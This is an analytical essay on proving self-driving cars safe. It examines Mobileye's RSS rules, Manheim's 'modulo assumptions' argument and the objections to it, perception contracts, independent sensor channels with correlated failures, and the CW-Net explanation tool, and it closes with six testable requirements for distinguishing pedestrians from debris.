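The proof depends on the parameters. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when *b_max*, the hardest braking the rear car allows for, is set to 8, the cars may crash. Raising *b_max* to 10 increases the safe gap to 27 metres. With no limit on *b_max*, the gap becomes 47 metres, because the rear car must allow for the front car stopping instantly, and traffic could not flow normally at that spacing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine how much risk everyone accepts.

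### How RSS treats pedestrians

RSS applies the same ideas to people, with different parameters. On a residential street pedestrians have priority, and someone standing still might set off in any direction. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a standing pedestrian accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, so she moves 50 cm. The car must be able to stop before it comes within 50 cm of her. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of 15 metres, but the same parameters give only about 5 metres.

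In other places the car has priority, for instance when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light or walking on the pavement beside a fast road. The car may then drive past at normal speed, assuming that she will stay there. It must brake if she steps out while it can still respond properly, but if she steps out too late for that and the car hits her, RSS does not hold the car responsible. The car may also assume that nobody will come out from behind a parked vehicle faster than some reasonable speed, which is another parameter that someone has to choose.

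RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a collision under these rules. According to the paper, no set of rules could guarantee that the car will never be in a collision. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from swerving into it.

### The proof begins after the label

For the planner, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully. The planner is therefore guaranteed not to cause a collision only if the software's picture of the road is right.

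Suppose the pale shape from the opening scene is a person standing in the lane, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With the parameters from the example above, the car needs about 26 metres to respond and stop. If the software labels her a pedestrian, the car can obey the rule and avoid her. If it labels her a bag that the car can drive through, the planner has no road user to keep its distance from, and the car hits her without breaking any rule that applies to the objects on the planner's list. The proof is still correct because it covers only the objects on that list.

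Smaller errors can have the same effect. The paper describes a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the sensing system puts the vehicle 5 metres from its true position, an error of about 3%, the planner may treat it as being at the roadside when it is actually in the lane. The car needs to brake at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in the lane, but hardly needs to brake if it is at the roadside.

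A proof about the planner is still useful, but how useful depends on how many collisions the planner causes. In a hypothetical fleet, perception errors cause the cars to hit 10 people in every 100,000, and planning errors cause them to hit 1 more. A perfect planner would reduce the total from 11 to 10.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked at Intel when it owned Mobileye, suggests that if an object's label keeps changing, the planner can use the worst reasonable assumptions for anything the object might be. This partial remedy would have helped at Tempe, where the label changed repeatedly. It does not help when the software consistently gives an object the wrong label, and a planner that applied the pedestrian rules to all debris would brake for every bag.

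### Manheim's case for provable safety

David Manheim (2024), who works on AI safety, used RSS to argue that engineers can prove useful things about machines in the physical world. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, he proposes to build up a guarantee in layers:

1. Start with a formally verified *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system. Engineers can already prove that such software never deadlocks and always finishes within a known time.
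2. Establish how often the sensors fail, as engineers do for other hardware, and add error detection and backups.
3. Prove that, given correct sensor data, the car does only what RSS allows.

The neural network that drives the car does not have to be verifiable. Manheim suggests putting simpler, verified code between the network and the controls, so that only commands the rules permit get through. Engineers could also train a much simpler model to imitate the network and verify the simpler model instead. "Modulo assumptions" means the guarantee holds as long as its assumptions do.

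Several readers objected. One, addressed as Oliver, said that RSS didn't mention pedestrians and described a toy world. He later accepted that the paper does cover them, but called its treatment cursory and pointed out that real pedestrians don't follow RSS. He also disputed Manheim's claim that cars following the rules would only *have* accidents if their sensors were incorrect, saying that the road might be slippery or the software might misread its layout.

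Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump in front of the car outside a crosswalk. He replied that ordinary engineering analysis can deal with slippery roads. He also said that no driver can both get anywhere and avoid everyone who leaps out from behind an obstacle, so a safe car only has to drive responsibly.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich wrote that the controller can be cautious at the right moments only if the perception system accurately estimates its own uncertainty, and that nobody can guarantee this for objects unlike those the system has learned from. The same problem arises in predicting how toddlers, deer or riders of some new kind of scooter will move. He concluded that safety in an open world "cannot be proved". Manheim agreed with this in general but denied that it affected his narrower claim about cars that do not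 cause accidents. Dietterich suggested the phrase "modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

Another commenter doubted that verified code could restrict the network usefully, because it would either block so much that the car could not drive well or allow commands that nobody could prove were safe. Manheim called this the most challenging part of the plan but thought it was solvable, because the distance rules are simple formulas and the code would mostly have to limit speed.

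### Which objections survive

Oliver was wrong that the rules ignore pedestrians, as the crash at Tempe illustrates. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, but even where pedestrians lack priority, RSS requires a car to brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance. With the parameters used above, a car at 45 mph needs about 47 metres to respond and stop, and Uber's lidar detected her from about 100 metres away. A car that had perceived her correctly and followed RSS would have stopped in time.

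He was right that they guarantee less than the word "safe" suggests. If a child runs out from the pavement of a fast road, the car can hit her at full speed and still have followed RSS. That may be the most anyone can ask of a car with no time to brake, but somebody chose how fast it was going.

The objection about perception is much more damaging. Manheim's reply doesn't answer it, because he treats sensor errors as a component reliability problem. A manufacturer can measure on a test bench how often a lidar unit breaks down, but when software labels a person as a bag, every component may be working as designed. The rate of such mistakes depends on the people the car encounters, so the manufacturer can't measure it on a test bench. The narrower claim doesn't avoid the problem either, because a car that runs over someone in plain view has caused the accident by any reasonable definition.

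Dietterich's conclusion is also stronger than this problem requires. A maker could measure how often its car fails to brake for a defined set of people in defined conditions, and state an upper limit on that rate, without proving that its perception works on everything in the world. This evidence would be statistical and would prove nothing about anyone outside the set, but it would replace the assumption that perception is correct with a number others could check.

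Verified code that checks the network's commands must identify an object as a bag before letting the car drive through it, so it depends on a classifier too. If the code relies only on class-agnostic detection, which finds objects without identifying them, the car will stop for every bag. Manheim's optimism therefore seems reasonable for slow, quiet streets, but the commenter's dilemma remains on motorways.

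### Correcting perception while the car drives

Some researchers try to extend the guarantee to perception. A *perception contract* specifies how wrong a perception system may be by listing, for each true situation, all the readings the system may produce. The system's actual readings must always fall within this list, which researchers call *conformance*, and the controller must keep the car safe for every reading on it.

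A moving car has sensor readings but no direct access to the true situation, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the contract in reverse. The researchers' software works out which true situations could have produced a given reading, then acts as if the riskiest one were real. For instance, if the cameras reported a car 30 metres ahead but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 33 metres, the software would control the speed as if the gap were 22 metres. The researchers can prove that the car stays safe if the true situation is always among those the software considers.

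They estimated the possible situations with a neural network that produces a range of answers instead of a single one. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true situations from three hours of simulated driving. They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to follow another car and stay in its lane. Three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios.

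Without the correction, the car finished safely in all nine scenarios with clear skies and in none of the 45 with rain and fog. It hit the car ahead or left its lane each time. The correction preserved safety in 33 of those 45 scenarios, or 73%. (The controllers used the RSS formula for emergency braking, so the uncorrected runs also show how little a sound formula may help when the readings are wrong, though the results don't separate collisions from lane departures.)

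In the other 12 scenarios, the network's range of possible situations sometimes left out the true one, so the proof did not apply. In a separate check on new data, the range included the true situation 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%. The choice of controller also seems to matter a good deal. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller but only 6 with another. Some controllers may cope better than others when the range briefly leaves out the true situation.

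With the correction, the car took on average 2.8% longer in the 33 rescued scenarios than it would have with perfect perception. That adds less than two seconds to a one-minute drive, so the car was clearly not creeping along. But completion time is a poor measure of false alarms, because a needless hard stop can injure someone while adding only a few seconds.

The tests included no pedestrians, and the method would be hard to extend to people and bags. Suppose the software reports "bag, 40 metres". If the training data included even one person who produced that reading, a person is the riskiest of the possible situations, so the car will brake for every such bag. If the data included no such person, the network may leave that possibility out, and the guarantee fails when the object is a person. Weighing each possibility by its probability would be more sensible, but the car would need calibrated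 probabilities and a decision threshold, and it would lose the all-or-nothing proof.

### Multiplying two miss rates

A company can also try to make perception errors rare by using two or more *independent sensing channels*, each able to detect hazards alone. Weast proposes one channel with only cameras and another with radar and lidar. If each channel misses one hazard in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both miss one hazard in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

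The result depends on how the car combines the channels. In this invented example, each channel also raises a false alarm for one harmless object in 100.

| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, either can brake | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 100 |
| Two channels, both must agree | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three channels, two must agree | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

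With two channels, the car reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a majority vote among three channels, which can reduce both.

Using two channels is attractive because each needs only a modest test. Weast calculates that two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours, and that 100 cars could prove the rate for one channel in a few months. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it would be 2,000 times safer based on his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours for humans.

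Multiplying the two channels' miss rates can give too low a figure when the same conditions cause both to fail. Suppose both channels work perfectly in 99% of encounters. The other 1% involve people in dark, wet clothing at night, and each channel misses one in ten of them. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, so testing them separately would give the same result as before. If the misses within that 1% are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same person is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 given by multiplying the overall rates. If both channels always miss the same people, the combined miss rate is 1 in 1,000, no better than with one channel.

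Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for this with a factor *c*, defined so that the chance of two channels failing together is at most *c* times the product of their separate failure rates. Independent channels have a *c* of 1, and the channels in the example above have a *c* of 100. If three channels each have a miss rate of *p* and a false-alarm rate of *p*, the chance of either error after a majority vote is at most 6*cp*². With *p* at one in 100,000 per hour and *c* at 1, this limit is 0.6 per billion hours, which meets their target of one. The limit exceeds the target once *c* is above about 1.7, and when *c* is 100 it is 60 times the target.

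The paper argues that *c* should be small because different sensors tend to make different mistakes. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In fog, a camera may miss a real object while lidar detects one that isn't there. If fog makes the lidar detect dangers everywhere, the car will drive slowly, so a needless stop will do less harm. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the paper does not measure *c*.

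The rate at which two channels fail together is hard to measure because someone has to observe those failures. To show directly that both channels miss the same hazard less than once in a billion hours, a company would need about three billion hours of driving without such a miss, by the rule of three. The method was supposed to make that much driving unnecessary. Testers can learn faster by concentrating on conditions likely to affect both channels, such as wet nights, but they will only discover the shared causes they think to test.

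Some shared causes of failure are unrelated to the sensors. If the same annotators labelled the training data for both channels and marked some crouching people as debris, both channels may learn the mistake. The channels may also share a rule that discards small objects, or a definition of what is safe to drive over.

### What an explanation does not guarantee

The Motional robotaxi that stopped for a cyclist its planner had failed to detect was equipped with a tool called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the research in September 2026. According to MIT, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes labelled with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle".

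CW-Net sits in the middle of a learned planner, and the last part of the planner has to use CW-Net's concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner, so that adding it would not change how the car drives. On the test track, it helped safety drivers predict what the car would do. A larger online study, using situations recorded in Las Vegas, found the same for non-experts.

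This is useful in a supervised test car. A driver who knows that the planner has not detected cyclists can slow down or take over earlier, and engineers can repair the fault. Motional hopes that CW-Net will be a step towards more transparent and predictable systems. But helping someone anticipate a car's behaviour does not by itself limit how often the car fails. A driverless robotaxi has nobody to act on the explanation, and pedestrians never receive it.

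Researchers also disagree somewhat about how far to trust such explanations. Kenny told MIT that CW-Net is "causally faithful", meaning its concepts are the real reasons for the car's decisions. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, although that paper and the CW-Net paper share an author, Julie Shah of MIT. They argue that a network can activate a concept alongside a decision without the concept causing it, so a car might report "passenger pickup" when that has no bearing on what it is doing.

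In their own version, Rountree and colleagues train the network so that inactive concepts have no effect on the output, active concepts are enough to reproduce it, and the effects of separate concepts add up. They tested it on simulated aircraft control, a simple racing game and photographs of birds. It should make explanations more faithful, but they claim only to measure a concept's effect on the network's output, not whether the concept matches what is on the road. For example, "harmless debris ahead" may be the true reason a car drove on, even if the object was a person.

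### Six requirements

A company that claims to have a predictable way of telling people from bags should be able to meet the following requirements. The numbers are examples, and a regulator could choose others.

1. **A defined set of people and conditions.** The company lists the people its promise covers, including those who are crouching, lying down, carrying large bags or wearing ponchos. It also states the speeds, distances, light and weather. Testers can then check whether a given case is inside the set.
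2. **A bounded miss rate.** The car fails to brake in time for at most 1 in 10,000 of these people, with 95% confidence. The limit applies to each group separately, because a good average could hide a high miss rate for people lying in the road.
3. **A bounded false-alarm rate.** The car brakes hard for at most 1 in 100 harmless objects, drawn from a list that includes drifting bags. The same software must meet this limit and the limit on misses, with the same settings.
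4. **A deadline for the decision.** The car starts to brake while it can still stop, which for the pale shape means within about 1.2 seconds. A correct decision after the deadline counts as a miss.
5. **Safe behaviour when unsure.** If the car cannot identify an object by some earlier point, it slows to a speed that gives it more time. It also has a way to get moving again, so that it doesn't wait indefinitely for a bin to cross.
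6. **Evidence that the bounds hold on real roads.** The company checks its limits against a representative sample of real encounters, which people outside the development team have labelled. It repeats the check when it changes the software.

The table scores each approach on what its published description offers.

| Requirement | RSS | Manheim's layers | Perception contracts | Independent channels | CW-Net |
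|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined people and conditions | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Bounded miss rate | Only if perception is right | Only if perception is right | Only with full conformance | Only if *c* is known | No |
| Bounded false-alarm rate | No | No | No | Only if *c* is known | No |
| Deadline | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safe when unsure | Partly | Partly | Yes, in principle | Partly | No |
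| Evidence from real roads | No | No | No | No | No |

RSS gets partial credit for its definitions because it specifies how people may move, but not what they may look like. Perception contracts also get partial credit because the researchers specified the roads and weather but included no people. The response time in the RSS formula is an explicit deadline, and a verified microkernel would help engineers prove that the software meets it. RSS also makes the car cautious about hidden areas and about other cars whose route is unclear, but it has no rule for an object whose category is uncertain.

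CW-Net scores badly because its developers built it for another purpose. It could still help a company meet the requirements by showing engineers which kinds of people the planner fails to detect.

A car could combine the approaches, using RSS for its distances, a perception contract for uncertain measurements and three channels to reduce errors. This would help with the deadline and with behaviour under uncertainty. There would still be no established limit on how often the car mistakes a person for a bag, because each method relies on a fact about perception that its developers have assumed or only partly measured.
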